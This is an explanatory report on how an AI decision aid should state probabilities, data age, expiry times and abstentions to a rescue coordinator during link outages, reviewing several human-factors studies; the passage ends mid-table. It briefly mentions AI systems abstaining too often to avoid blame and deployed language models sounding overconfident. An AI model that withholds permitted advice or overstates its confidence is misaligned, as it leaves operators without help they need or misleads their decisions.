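This is almost 100% if a is a billion and b is one, and almost zero if those values are swapped. Since the system has ruled out neither case, its range still runs from zero to 100%, even after ten fairly clear observations. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Engineers can avoid it by excluding extreme starting opinions, but choosing which ones to exclude takes the kind of judgement that the range was meant to make unnecessary.

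The third proposal is **a probability with a separate statement of its basis**. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2020) argues that someone whose best guess is 0.37 should give that number and add how far she would expect it to move after another hour's thought. Replacing it with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" would remove information. In the helicopter case, rounding 62% to "about 60%" would turn a small expected gain into a toss-up.

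This proposal fails if the reader discounts the same doubt twice. A coordinator who reads "70%, low confidence" may lower the figure to 55% and keep the helicopter at base, although the system had already allowed for its doubts when it calculated 70%. The proposal is still the best of the three, because the coordinator can use the number to make a decision that can't wait and the statement to decide whether to wait. But the statement has to be concrete, because readers can easily mistake "low confidence" for a reason to lower the figure. They are unlikely to make that mistake with "A radar sweep at 14:30 could move this to 0% or 100%."

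### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

American intelligence agencies have tried the third proposal for years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, sets the rules in its directive *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015). The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. It rates likelihood on a seven-band scale, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). To prevent confusion, analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

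Much of the directive would suit the rescue centre. Analysts following it should state what causes the uncertainty, including gaps in the information and how current it is. They should separate evidence from assumptions, identify signs that would change a judgement, and say whether the judgement differs from the previous one. The directive's verbal bands would suit the centre less well, because "likely" covers 55% to 80% and the helicopter's break-even point falls inside that band. At 56% the coordinator would lose 1 point on average by sending it, and at 79% she would gain almost 5.

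The confidence levels have caused more trouble. A critique from the National Intelligence University (2024), based on information up to April 2019, found that agencies mostly agreed on three levels (high, moderate and low) but not on how to choose between them. All put most weight on source quality, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and senior readers were confused. The critique's options are to improve the guidance, define the levels more rigorously, replace them or leave them unchanged.

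It also calls it nonsensical to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but that the analysts have low confidence in this. Yet the CIA's director told Bush something very similar about al-Kibar. He was sure the reactor was part of a weapons programme but could offer only low confidence because nobody had found the programme's other parts.

Whether such a statement makes sense depends on what "confidence" means. Friedman and Zeckhauser separate three meanings:

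- **Reliability of available evidence** is how far the judgement rests on facts about this case and not on prior assumptions. A doctor who calls a rare disease very unlikely only because it is rare may be right, but she hasn't tested the patient.
- **Range of reasonable opinion** is how widely informed people could differ. Before the Abbottabad raid, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was there at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%.
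- **Responsiveness to new information** is how far the judgement might move with further work.

On the first meaning, "almost certain, low confidence" is coherent, and it describes the doctor. On the third, the critique is partly right, because a forecast that is almost certain can't be expected to move far, so its resilience can't be very low. The average move is largest if the next observation settles the question. In that case, a 70% forecast moves by 42 percentage points on average, but a 97% forecast moves by less than 6, because it will probably rise by only three.

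Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people use these distinctions. They gave 223 national security officials at the National War College short descriptions of three decisions, one of them a hostage rescue, and varied the probability and the three kinds of confidence independently. All four affected the officials' answers. Responsiveness had its largest effect on willingness to delay, as it should. In a second survey, 1,000 people without special training rated the three kinds of confidence in their own political forecasts. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time.

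Less encouragingly, disagreement among analysts increased officials' support for delay even when the analysts said that more work was unlikely to change their estimate. Support averaged 5.0 out of 7 when the analysts disagreed and 4.3 when they agreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this response a sensible second step. In the helicopter case, waiting would just lose the coordinator a point, unless the coordinator had reason to doubt that the data wouldn't change. The surveys measured opinions about written scenarios, so they don't show that the extra information led to better decisions.

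Responsiveness matters most to the rescue centre because it affects the decision to act or wait. The other two can help explain it. If someone learns that a forecast is unreliable because the wind reading is missing, they also learn which reading to look for.

### When a recommendation should expire

The recommendation needs an *expiry time*, after which nobody should use it without fresh data. In the act-or-wait calculation, someone kept moving area A to follow the drifting boat. If the link fails after the message arrives, area A stays where it is on the coordinator's chart while the boat drifts out of it.

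Suppose the 70% is the chance that the boat will be in area A when the helicopter arrives, if it takes off at 14:00. If the boat leaves the area at a rate of 0.1 per hour and doesn't come back, a delay of t hours lowers the chance to 0.7e^(−0.1t). The preferred action changes at 60%, so the advice expires after

ln(0.7/0.6) / 0.1 = 1.54 hours,

which is 15:32. In general, if a correct search gains G and a wrong one loses L, the break-even probability is p* = L/(G + L). A recommendation with initial probability p₀ and leaving rate λ then expires after ln(p₀/p*)/λ.

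| Case | The advice expires after |
|---|---|
| As above | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| The boat leaves the area four times as fast | 23 minutes |
| A wrong search loses 5 points instead of 15 | 7 hours 25 minutes |
| The chance at 14:00 is 90% instead of 70% | 4 hours 3 minutes |

All four recommendations could rest on the same 10:00 position. A rule that position reports are good for five hours would let the coordinator use the second recommendation too long and make her abandon the third too soon.

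Ageing data alone never makes some advice expire. If an airfield is open 90% of the time and an 80% chance is enough to justify using it, the advice to use it holds however old the data gets. Other advice expires early for reasons unrelated to the data. By 21:00, for example, it may be dark or the helicopter crew may have reached their limit on duty hours. The expiry time should be the earliest time at which any of these factors, including the age of the data, would change the preferred action.

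The leaving rate is an estimate. If it could be 0.2 instead of 0.1, the advice might expire at 14:46. The system should favour the earlier time when using the advice late is dangerous, and the later time when the coordinator has nothing better to use.

The message should give the expiry as a clock time. If it said "valid for 92 minutes" and reached the coordinator at 14:50, she might use it until 16:22, when the chance that the boat is in area A would be down to 55% and sending the helicopter would do more harm than good on average. "Take off by 15:30" stays correct however late it arrives. Expired advice may still be right. At 15:32 the boat is still more likely to be in area A than not, but the coordinator has to weigh the decision again.

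### When to give no recommendation

A system should abstain when the operator would do better without its advice. The calculation so far compared the search with keeping the helicopter at base, which scores 0. An experienced coordinator with her own plan might expect to score v. Following the system's recommendation is then better only if

10p − 15(1 − p) > v, or p > (15 + v)/25.

If her own plan is worth 4 points, the system should recommend area A only when its probability is above 76%. At 70%, it should leave the decision to her. Suppose instead that a trainee is alone on the night shift and, without advice, would probably send the helicopter the wrong way, losing 5 points on average. The system should then recommend area A above 40%. A larger loss from a wrong search also raises the threshold. If a wrong search lost 40 points and v were 0, the threshold would be 80%.

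So a fixed rule such as "abstain below 70%" would leave the trainee without help when he most needs it. Estimating v is the hard part, but a rescue service could do it from past cases by comparing the plans coordinators made on their own with where the boats turned out to be.

The calculation also needs a credible probability. If the missing inputs form a combination that has never occurred, the system should abstain regardless of the figure it calculates, unless the operator has no plan.

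Advising the coordinator to keep the helicopter at base is a recommendation, which may be wrong, rather than an abstention. The system also has to send a message when it abstains, because silence could mean a broken link. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision aid that notifies the human when it doesn't have enough data for a recommendation. A useful notice would include what the system does know: "No recommendation. Wind readings missing since 12:30. The boat can't be more than 40 km from its 10:00 position."

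ODNI's directive says human analysts should not avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong. Developers may be tempted to let an AI system do this by abstaining too often, since nobody can blame it for advice it didn't give.

### Withdrawing advice during an outage

Suppose that at 14:20 the mainland receives a reliable sighting south of area A, and the chance that the boat is in the area falls to 30%. Sending the helicopter there would now lose 7.5 points on average, so the system should withdraw its recommendation. It should do the same if a decisive input turns out to be wrong, such as a 10:00 position that belonged to another boat. It needn't withdraw the recommendation if the chance falls from 70% to 65%, because the advice is the same.

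But the link has failed again, and the withdrawal may not get through. The mainland may have learned something the coordinator hasn't, but that possibility alone is no reason to lower the 70%. If the news is equally likely to have raised the figure to 90% or lowered it to 50%, the average is still 70%. If there is also an even chance that the link is working, and the system would have used it to withdraw bad advice but not to confirm good advice, the absence of a withdrawal raises the figure to 77%. The coordinator now has more reason to try the telephone, but no reason to abandon the plan.

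The system can't count on being able to withdraw a recommendation later, so each one has to include an expiry time and any conditions for withdrawal that the coordinator can check without the link, such as "void if the wind at your own station passes 30 knots". The message also needs a serial number, so that she can tell which of two recommendations is newer if they arrive in the wrong order, and instructions for what to do once the advice has lapsed. Software on the island can automatically remove an expired search area from the chart, since this requires only a clock.

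### A message for the coordinator

The missing input that is easiest to get is whether the boat's mast is standing. Suppose it is equally likely to be standing or down, and the boat has a 90% chance of being in area A if it is standing and a 50% chance if it is down. Calling the harbour to ask takes two minutes, and the delay loses about 0.03 points. If the coordinator calls and then sends the helicopter only if the mast is standing, she can expect 0.5 × 7.5 − 0.03 ≈ 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for sending it at once. The best recommendation is therefore to call first.

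| Part | Message no. 14, calculated at 14:00 |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Ask the harbour whether the mast is standing. If it is, or if nobody answers by 14:10, send the helicopter to area A. If it is down, keep the helicopter at base. |
| Expiry time | Take off by 15:30. After that, use your own plan. |
| Probability | 70% that the boat will be in area A when the helicopter arrives (90% with the mast standing, 50% with it down). |
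| Oldest decisive input | The boat's position at 10:00. |
| Missing or inferred | Mast: unknown. Wind: 18 knots, estimated from nearby stations (5–31). |
| What would change the advice | A sighting outside area A, or wind above 30 knots at your station. |

The probability line names the event so that when the coordinator passes on the 70%, the helicopter crew don't mistake it for their chance of finding the boat. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* that a figure passed between programs and people is usable at the next step only if it comes with a record of what it is about, whose uncertainty it expresses and what decision it should serve. If one program drops that information, they point out, nobody further along can restore it.

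A table could be too much for a coordinator who is already handling two radios. Reading it takes about half a minute, which by the earlier estimate makes a difference of less than a hundredth of a point, but each extra line also takes up some of her attention, and she may miss the one that matters. Friedman and Zeckhauser's officials took in several statements about uncertainty at once, but they were answering a survey and didn't have a search to run at the same time.

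It would be better to put the lines in the order she needs them. ODNI's directive requires the main message up front. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study of how analysts should present AI-based intelligence to British officials, recommends layers, with a conclusion that any reader can follow and details of the system's performance and limitations available on request. The coordinator could see the first two lines and open the rest if she had time or doubts. The expiry time should be in the top layer, because she might otherwise act on the advice at 16:00 without having opened the details.

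The message should include only information that could change what the operator does in the next hour. That excludes the number of simulated boats and reminders that all forecasts are uncertain. Longo describes how an organisation's oversight rules tend to become prompts on the operator's screen, and questions whether such requirements support her judgement or merely demonstrate control on paper. Information that only an investigator would need can go in a log.

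The same order works when the link is failing. The system should send the recommendation and its expiry time together in the first and smallest packet, repeat that packet if necessary, and then send the remaining lines. If the link fails after the first packet, the coordinator still has "Ask harbour about mast. If standing, or no answer by 14:10, helicopter to area A. Take off by 15:30."

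## How people respond to signals of data age and uncertainty

The message "Take off by 15:30" protects the coordinator only if she notices the time and acts on it. A designer can't calculate whether she will. Researchers have tested parts of the question in experiments, and have observed and interviewed people who work over delayed links.

The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Reliance is what the operator does with the advice, while trust is an attitude she can report in a questionnaire. Lee and See write in *Trust in automation* that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely. But trust and reliance can differ. The coordinator may distrust the drift model but follow it because she has no plan of her own, or trust it but overrule it because a fisherman has just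 phoned with a sighting.

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) measures appropriate reliance with two percentages. *Positive predictive power* is how often the system was right when the operator followed it. *Negative predictive power* is how often it was wrong when she didn't. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right. The operator follows 80, including 65 of the right ones, and overrules the other 20, of which 15 are wrong. Her scores are 65/80, or 81%, and 15/20, or 75%. If she had tossed a coin to decide whether to follow each recommendation, she would have scored about 70% and 30%, so only the amounts above those figures reflect skill.

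These measures need many cases, because a single outcome depends partly on luck. If a sound forecast gives a 70% chance that the boat is in an area, sending the helicopter there is a good decision, even if the boat turns out to be somewhere else.

### "Data are 15 h old"

In one experiment, people saw the same kind of age label that the coordinator might see. Fallon, Blaha and colleagues collected the data (*A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*, 2019), and Lebiere and colleagues describe the task in detail.

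Sixteen people searched aerial images for a red circle. Before each search, they chose one of two assistants to point an arrow towards it. A human "commander" was always right, but his arrow took five seconds to appear. An automated assistant's arrow appeared at once but was right on only 70% of trials, and otherwise pointed to a random place. Anyone who followed a wrong arrow saw it disappear at the false location, and then had to search unaided or call the commander.

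Before they chose, participants saw the age of the automated assistant's data ("Data are 15 h old"), the number of sensors that had detected the target, or both, depending on the condition. When both appeared, they were either in a sentence or in a graphic with one circle per sensor. The circles were white for data one hour old and got darker with age, until they matched the background at 36 hours.

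The assistant failed whenever the data was more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor. Someone who saw both cues could have predicted every failure, but someone who saw only the data's age would have missed the failures that occurred when fresh data came from a single sensor.

Participants rated the assistant's reliability at 75% when they saw only the age, 74% when they saw only the number of sensors, 82% when they saw both cues in text and 80% when they saw both in the graphic. Its actual reliability was 70% in every condition. People with both cues may have rated it higher because they could avoid more failures, and so judged the assistant by how well it did when they chose to use it. If so, a high rating partly reflects the operator's skill in choosing when to use it, and a developer shouldn't treat it as a measure of the system.

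Lebiere and colleagues studied the choices themselves with a computer model of human memory. Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues had built the model from the same data in *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*. It stores each trial as a memory of the cues, the choice and the result, gives more weight to recent and frequent experiences, and picks the assistant with the shortest predicted search. Lebiere and colleagues report that the model matches the participants' predictive power scores well, but the rates below come from the model, not the participants.

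| Cues shown | Chose the automated assistant | Assistant was right when chosen | Assistant would have failed when not chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 72% | 77% | about half the time |
| Number of sensors only | 67% | 79% | about half the time |
| Both | 82% | 82% | 81% |

These rates imply that, with both cues, the simulated person chose the assistant on about 96% of the trials where it was right, but also on about half of the trials where the cues showed it would fail. With the age alone, the figures were about 79% and 55%. The extra cue mostly stopped the simulated person from rejecting good advice, but did much less to stop them from accepting bad advice.

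One reason may be that a mistake wasted so little time. In the model's starting memories, a search takes 3 seconds with a correct arrow and 8 seconds with the commander's help. Suppose following a wrong arrow wastes 3 seconds before the person calls the commander. Someone who ignored the cues and always chose the automated assistant would take an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 11 = 5.4 seconds, while someone who used the cues perfectly would take 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.5 seconds. Using the cues perfectly therefore saves only 0.9 seconds per search. A coordinator who ignores an age label could lose an hour of daylight, so she has a much better reason to read it.

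The experiment doesn't show whether text or graphics work better. The two average ratings differ by two points, while individual ratings typically varied by 11 to 15 points. The model can't show which is better either, because its inputs, the data's age and the number of sensors, are the same for both formats. The timestamp experiments described earlier found differences between formats, but they tested how well people read an age, not whether people then relied on the advice. Fallon and colleagues also warn that extra information about a system can add to the operator's workload.

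Lebiere and colleagues used the model to predict how people would respond to a run of failures that the cues don't explain. Extra failures cut the assistant's reliability from 70% to about 63%. Spreading these over the whole session made the simulated people choose the commander 8 to 12 percentage points more often. Putting them all in the first third added another 7 to 9 points, while putting them in the middle third had about the same effect as spreading them out. A rescue service that introduced its system in a stormy month might therefore find that staff avoid it long after the weather improves.

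After an unusually good start, however, the simulated people used the assistant more in cases where it would fail. Training with full information, meaning both cues, helped them make better use of the commander when only one cue remained. These are a model's predictions, which nobody has yet tested on people.

### A probability beside an old picture

A coordinator may also have to decide how much weight to give a percentage. Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, analysed the decisions of 324 students who judged whether a flight route was safe. Each student saw a 15-minute-old radar image with the planned route drawn on it. A route was safe if it would stay at least 20 nautical miles from dangerous weather for the next 45 minutes. The students judged a single route on some trials and chose between two on others.

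One group had only the radar image. The other three also saw a probability beside each route, such as "37%", from a tool that estimated *cumulative risk*, the chance that the aircraft would come too close to a storm at least once during the 45 minutes. People find such risks hard to work out, especially when the storms are moving. The researchers used records of real storms, so they knew how every route would turn out and could set each tool's accuracy. Students had to learn from the results how accurate their tool was.

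After each decision, students stated how confident they were. The table gives the Brier scores (lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25).

| Tool | Tool's Brier score | Students' Brier score | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.24 | 4.16 |
| About as accurate as forecasts at the time | 0.18 | 0.22 | 4.02 |
| Moderately accurate | 0.09 | 0.18 | 4.57 |
| Highly accurate | 0.04 | 0.14 | 4.58 |

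Without the tool, the students did hardly better than chance. They did better with a more accurate tool, so they were clearly using the probabilities. But they gained only part of the benefit they would have had from adopting the tool's probability as their own, which would have brought their scores close to the tool's. With the most accurate tool, their scores moved halfway from 0.24 to 0.04. With the realistic one, they moved about a third of the way from 0.24 to 0.18.

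The trust ratings didn't rise with the quality of the tool. Students with the realistic tool reported slightly less trust than those with no tool, though chance could explain that difference. Cutting the tool's Brier score from 0.09 to 0.04 improved the students' results but left their trust almost unchanged. Parmar and Thomas suspect that the questionnaire suits warning systems better than tools that display a probability. Whether or not they are right, a rescue service would learn little about how well its staff use a new system by asking whether they trust it.

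The second part of the experiment may also show how old data affects decisions. Students made four decisions about each storm, 45 minutes apart in the storm's time. Before the first decision they saw a loop of earlier images that showed which way the storm was moving, but they didn't see an updated loop before the other three. Their decisions got steadily worse, although Parmar and Thomas had expected them to improve as the students got to know the storm. The researchers suggest that the loop, which was more than two hours old by the fourth decision, had become too old to be useful.

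That explanation is plausible but untested. Students got no feedback until after the fourth decision, and the later decisions may have been harder. The current image was always 15 minutes old, so the experiment can't show whether students would have been more careful with an older one. They might not have been, since in Dumont and colleagues' test of radar images, longer delays had no consistent effect on people's confidence.

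### Numbers, colours and words

Operators who underuse a percentage might respond better to a simpler signal. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared decimal numbers with traffic lights. The 104 participants, about half of them students, played customer service staff at a Wi-Fi adapter company. They chose one of eight prepared replies to each of ten emails. An AI system ranked the replies and marked each with either a number or a coloured light. Participants knew that its first choice was right 80% of the time. For the two emails where it was wrong, the right reply ranked second.

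The two groups did equally well on most emails but differed on three:

- On the fourth email, 96% of the number group and 80% of the traffic-light group chose the right reply. The researchers don't know why.
- On the sixth, the figures were 96% and 84%. The AI gave its first choice 0.50 and its second 0.24, which appeared as a yellow and a red light.
- On the ninth, the order reversed, with 66% of the number group right and 88% of the traffic-light group. The scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both appeared as yellow.

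Markus and colleagues discuss the sixth and ninth emails as the AI's errors, although elsewhere in the paper they name the fourth and ninth. They think a red light beside the right reply put people off it. They also think people could see from two yellow lights that the AI had no clear preference, whereas 0.57 against 0.43 still seemed to show one.

The coordinator would need to respond to the same numbers differently from a customer service worker. A worker who sees a tie can reread the email in seconds, so a signal that prompts him to do so is useful. The coordinator might have one helicopter, two search areas at 57% and 43%, and no way to check further. Showing a yellow light for both areas would hide which one is the better choice.

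The evidence for any difference is also weak. The researchers made nine comparisons, which increased the likelihood that at least one would look significant by chance. A common strict correction divides the usual 5% threshold by nine, and none of the three differences would pass it. The traffic lights didn't make the work easier either. Participants rated their workload at 32 out of 100 with the lights and 27 with numbers, a difference that was not significant. Every participant saw one signal or the other, so the experiment can't show whether either was better than no signal.

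Operators may also want to know why a system is uncertain. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), participants diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI agent called Daphne. Each participant completed one session in which Daphne described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, and another in which it gave numbers and a detailed justification. Both sessions mixed fairly clear diagnoses with very uncertain ones.

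Participants performed significantly worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the fuller explanations helped most in those cases. This supports telling the coordinator what the uncertainty depends on. But the fuller explanations differed from the basic ones in both their numbers and their justifications, so the result can't show which of the two helped. If the numbers alone helped, a message over a failing link could leave out the justifications.

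Longer explanations don't always help people judge when to rely on a system. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works, cites evidence that explanations make people more likely to accept a system's advice without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. Explanations reduce excessive reliance only when they make checking the advice easier than doing the task. If the coordinator can look at her own wind gauge, the note "Wind estimated from nearby stations" helps her check the advice easily, whereas three paragraphs about the drift model would not.

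A language model's wording is itself a signal of confidence. Moghaddam and Alipour report that deployed models rarely hedge unless asked, and tend to be strongly overconfident when asked to express their confidence. They cite experiments that link such wording to greater reliance and more errors among readers. A model that writes "the lifeboat is on call today" from a month-old roster may therefore do more harm than giving no answer, because without an answer the coordinator might have phoned the harbour.

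Telling the user the roster's date would help her more than a standard warning that the answer may be out of date. Adding "probably" to every sentence would help no more than that warning.

### Working with a delay of seconds

Someone who controls a robot over a slow link is also using old data, because her screen shows where the arm was a moment ago. Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 expert operators about this for *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency*. Four maintained or dismantled nuclear reactors, three worked underwater, three disposed of explosives and three were surgeons.

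The delay operators accepted depended on how serious a mistake would be and whether they had an alternative. The nuclear and surgical operators noticed no delay when controlling their systems directly and considered this essential. Some said they would refuse to use a delayed system. Bomb disposal operators accepted a delay of about a second when they needed to work without a cable. One underwater operator's team worked with a variable delay of two seconds because of a fault. They adapted with practice and could still replace components and join connectors.

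Operators described several ways of coping with delays. They could move more slowly, or make a small movement and wait to see the result before making another. They could also let the machine follow a movement programmed and checked in advance, but only to approach an object, not to handle it. On an acoustic link with a delay of up to a minute, one operator no longer steered the vehicle and sent only general commands and safety checks.

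As the delay grows, the person at the far end has to give goals instead of detailed instructions. The same applies to advice. A mainland system can suggest each turn of the helicopter if its messages arrive within seconds, but if they take 50 minutes, it should recommend an area and leave the flying to the crew. Another underwater operator, following instructions from experts on shore with a delay of 7 to 15 seconds, kept overshooting until he slowed down. His team also tried a 24-hour delay, which worked only when the instructions were clear and the people at sea understood the purpose of the mission in more detail.

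Operators in all four fields gave the highest priority to understanding what their system could and couldn't do. This scored 2.5 on the researchers' scale, where 3 means every operator considered something essential, while warnings about the system's condition scored 1.8. The surgeons were less interested in the engineering and were content to rely on the manufacturer's experts. On the whole, operators ranked understanding and practice above new technical aids. A rescue service might therefore get more from an afternoon of training with a deliberately delayed link than from another indicator on the screen.

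These interviews are limited evidence. Experienced people described how they think they work, and the nuclear operators were mostly guessing how they would deal with a delay they had never experienced. The account of the two-second fault comes from one person, and nobody measured how many more mistakes his team made.

### Hurried at five minutes, calm at fifteen

Delays of minutes change how a team makes decisions, and not always in the expected direction. *Tactical Scientific Decision-Making during Crewed Astrobiology Mars Missions* (Stevens, Kobs Nawotniak and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated Mars expeditions on volcanic terrain. Two crew members looked for rock samples, two others supported them from a nearby base, and a team of scientists acted as mission support on Earth. Messages between the crew and the scientists took either 5 or 15 minutes each way.

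The crew marked possible samples at three places and sent back photographs and descriptions. The scientists ranked the samples and returned a list, which had to arrive before the crew finished at the third place. With the shorter delay, the scientists could send the list ten minutes later and still be on time.

They nevertheless made more "frantic" decisions at 5 minutes than at 15. Stevens and colleagues suggest that the shorter delay made the scientists feel closely connected to the crew, so they kept trying to influence events. At 15 minutes they knew they couldn't do much and took a more "measured" approach. They waited for more information before deciding and often skipped updates that would have arrived too late. They also had to give more precise reasons for their ranking, because a question from the crew and its answer would have taken half an hour.

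If the rescue centre's link behaves the same way, the most troublesome delay may be one short enough to tempt the mainland to send corrections but long enough that they arrive out of date. Sending new recommendations at fixed times, with reasons, might prevent a stream of half-considered changes. But Stevens and colleagues observed the difference in mood without measuring the quality of the decisions. They had also planned the timetable around the 15-minute delay, which may have made that condition feel calmer. The advisers were human scientists, and an AI system wouldn't feel rushed, although the people supervising it might.

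The team also tested a narrower connection, which cut off the live video and reduced the photographs sent to the scientists from 8 megapixels to 3. Neither loss did much harm, because the crew sent close-up photographs and described what they saw. Hearing the crew think aloud mattered more, and the scientists called it critical to understanding the information they received. This is some evidence for sending a short explanation before a detailed chart when a link can't carry both.

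If no list arrived in time, the crew's fallback was to start on the sample they thought best. The list always arrived on time in these simulations, so nobody learned how well the crew would have chosen alone.

### What the experiments leave untested

The coordinator is a trained professional who may use her system for years, and the age of its data is only a rough guide to how accurate it is. Few of the participants were in that position.

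| Study | People | Age of data | Link | AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallon and colleagues | 16 participants | Varied, 1 to 36 hours | Not tested | Not shown |
| Parmar and Thomas | 324 students | Fixed at 15 minutes | Not tested | Varied |
| Markus and colleagues | 104, about half students | Not tested | Not tested | Varied |
| Dutta and colleagues | Participants in a spacecraft simulation | Not tested | Not tested | Varied |
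| Louca and colleagues | 13 expert operators | Not tested | Delays from none to a day, in interviews | Not tested |
| Stevens and colleagues | Scientists and trained crews | Not tested | Varied, delay and bandwidth | No AI adviser |

None of these studies varied data age, link quality and AI confidence together.

Students may respond differently from professionals, who can check the advice against their own knowledge and are accountable for the result. Experience could help a coordinator recognise a wrong forecast, but it could also make her too ready to overrule a correct one.

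The cues in the search experiment were also far more informative than real ones. The assistant was certain to fail when its data passed 24 hours, so a careful person could learn the rule exactly. A boat's position has no such limit and becomes a little less useful every minute. If people, like the model, missed half the failures when the cues predicted them perfectly, they will probably do no better with cues that are often wrong.

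Most experiments are short, too. Markus and colleagues' sessions took about 40 minutes. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, only 11 observed people more than once. People may read a warning carefully in their first hour but stop noticing it by their third month, and a short experiment can't detect this change.

Even a good signal doesn't guarantee that a person and a system will do better together than either would alone. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the two. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Parmar and Thomas's students fit this pattern, because they did better with the tool than without it but worse than the tool alone. This doesn't mean a rescue service should remove the coordinator, because the tool in that experiment had no missing inputs or broken link,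 and the radar picture was the only information the students had that it lacked. A coordinator may have other information that a tool lacks, such as a fisherman's report by telephone.

An experiment that combined the three factors could show whether coordinators lower a forecast because its data is old when the system has already done so. Researchers could give them the same well-calibrated 70% forecast with a position that is either one hour or four hours old. If they send the helicopter less often with the older position, they may be adjusting for age a second time, or they may sensibly be waiting for fresh data, which could change an old estimate more than a recent one. Only the state of the link can separate these explanations. If the link has failed completely and no fresh data can arrive before dark, the coordinators have no reason to wait, so any remaining difference is a mistake.

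## How operators should read advice when communications are degraded

Suppose message no. 14 reached the coordinator at 14:05, and the link has been down since. She called the harbour about the mast, but nobody answered, and the helicopter crew needed until 15:00 to get ready. At 14:55 she has to decide whether advice calculated almost an hour ago is still good enough to act on.

### Five questions before take-off

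She can ask, in this order:

1. When did someone observe the data that the decision depends on?
2. What could have changed since then?
3. Does the system detect which of its inputs are missing?
4. Does silence mean anything?
5. What would waiting cost?

The boat's position at 10:00 matters most, and it will be five hours old at take-off. The computer finished its calculation at 14:00 and the message arrived at 14:05, but neither time shows how old the position is. If a message gives no observation time, she should assume that the system has nothing newer than the last report she knows of. It is easier to ask about this before an emergency. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) advise military commanders to find out how often a system's data is updated before they rely on its advice.

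The system has already moved area A to allow for the boat's drift since 10:00. The chance that the boat is in the area has been falling since 14:00, at the rate used to set the expiry time, and will be about 63% at 15:00. The coordinator shouldn't lower that figure again for drift. She should look for changes the system couldn't have included, such as a tow from a passing ship or a front that has just arrived. Her own wind gauge shows 22 knots, below the 30 knots that would void the advice.

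She can answer the third question by comparing the message with data gaps she already knows about. Message no. 14 lists the mast as unknown and the wind as estimated. Suppose she also knows that a current meter off the island stopped transmitting at noon. If the message gives a current "measured at 13:30", some program has probably filled the gap without marking it, and she should doubt the 70% as well.

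Engineers can build part of this check into the system. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a design with an input guard that checks the format, range and integrity of incoming data. A separate monitor tracks the AI system and alerts a human supervisor, who can override the AI system. The guard also needs to check the age of the data, because a wind reading of 18 knots from this morning still has the right format and a plausible value.

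No withdrawal has arrived since 14:05. That would be mildly reassuring if the link might be working, but the heartbeat messages have stopped too, so the operator can't infer anything about the boat from the silence.

Sending the helicopter at 15:00 still gains about 0.8 points on average, and sending it after 15:32 would lose points. If no new information can reach her before then, she should send it now. But if the harbour master is certain to be back at his telephone at 15:10 and will know about the mast, waiting ten minutes for his answer is worth about 2.3 points, so she should wait, even though the satellite link is still dead.

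### Three rules for an outage

A rescue service may prefer a standing rule to five questions, especially for a trainee on the night shift. There are three obvious candidates.

The simplest approach is to take the cautious action whenever uncertainty is high, which works when a safe action exists. Flehmig and colleagues' system forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels. If the gas reaches the concentration at which it can burn, a separate system without AI shuts the operation down automatically. The shutdown is expensive and disruptive, so the forecast is meant to give operators time for milder measures. An operator who shut everything down after each uncertain forecast would keep the ship safe but waste money and lose most of the benefit of the forecasts.

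The coordinator has no such option. Keeping the helicopter at base saves fuel but leaves two people in a damaged boat. Suppose leaving them until morning scores −6 instead of 0 because they may not survive the night. Sending the helicopter is then better whenever the chance that they are in area A is above (15 − 6)/25, or 36%. The cautious rule would keep it at base even when that chance is 50%. Links also tend to fail in storms, so this rule would stop searches when crews most need them.

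The second rule, to discount all advice by a fixed amount during an outage, fails when the system has already allowed for the age of its data. If the discount is 20 percentage points, a sound forecast of 70% becomes 50%, and the coordinator keeps the helicopter at base when she should send it. The error grows if several people discount the same forecast. If a duty officer, the coordinator and the pilot each take off ten points because the link is down, the 70% becomes 40%.

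A fixed discount can also be too small. During outages, the overconfident system described earlier gives estimates of 90% that are right only 52% of the time. Taking off 20 points leaves 70%, so the coordinator would send the helicopter when she shouldn't. The rule is also inconsistent, because "70% inside the area" and "30% outside it" become 50% and 10%, which add up to only 60%.

The third rule is to follow the stated probability if someone has validated it on outages. If the check shows that advice stated at 90% was right 52% of the time, the coordinator uses 52%. The table shows the average result for each of the three rules, in points.

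| Situation during an outage | Cautious action | 20 points off | Validated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
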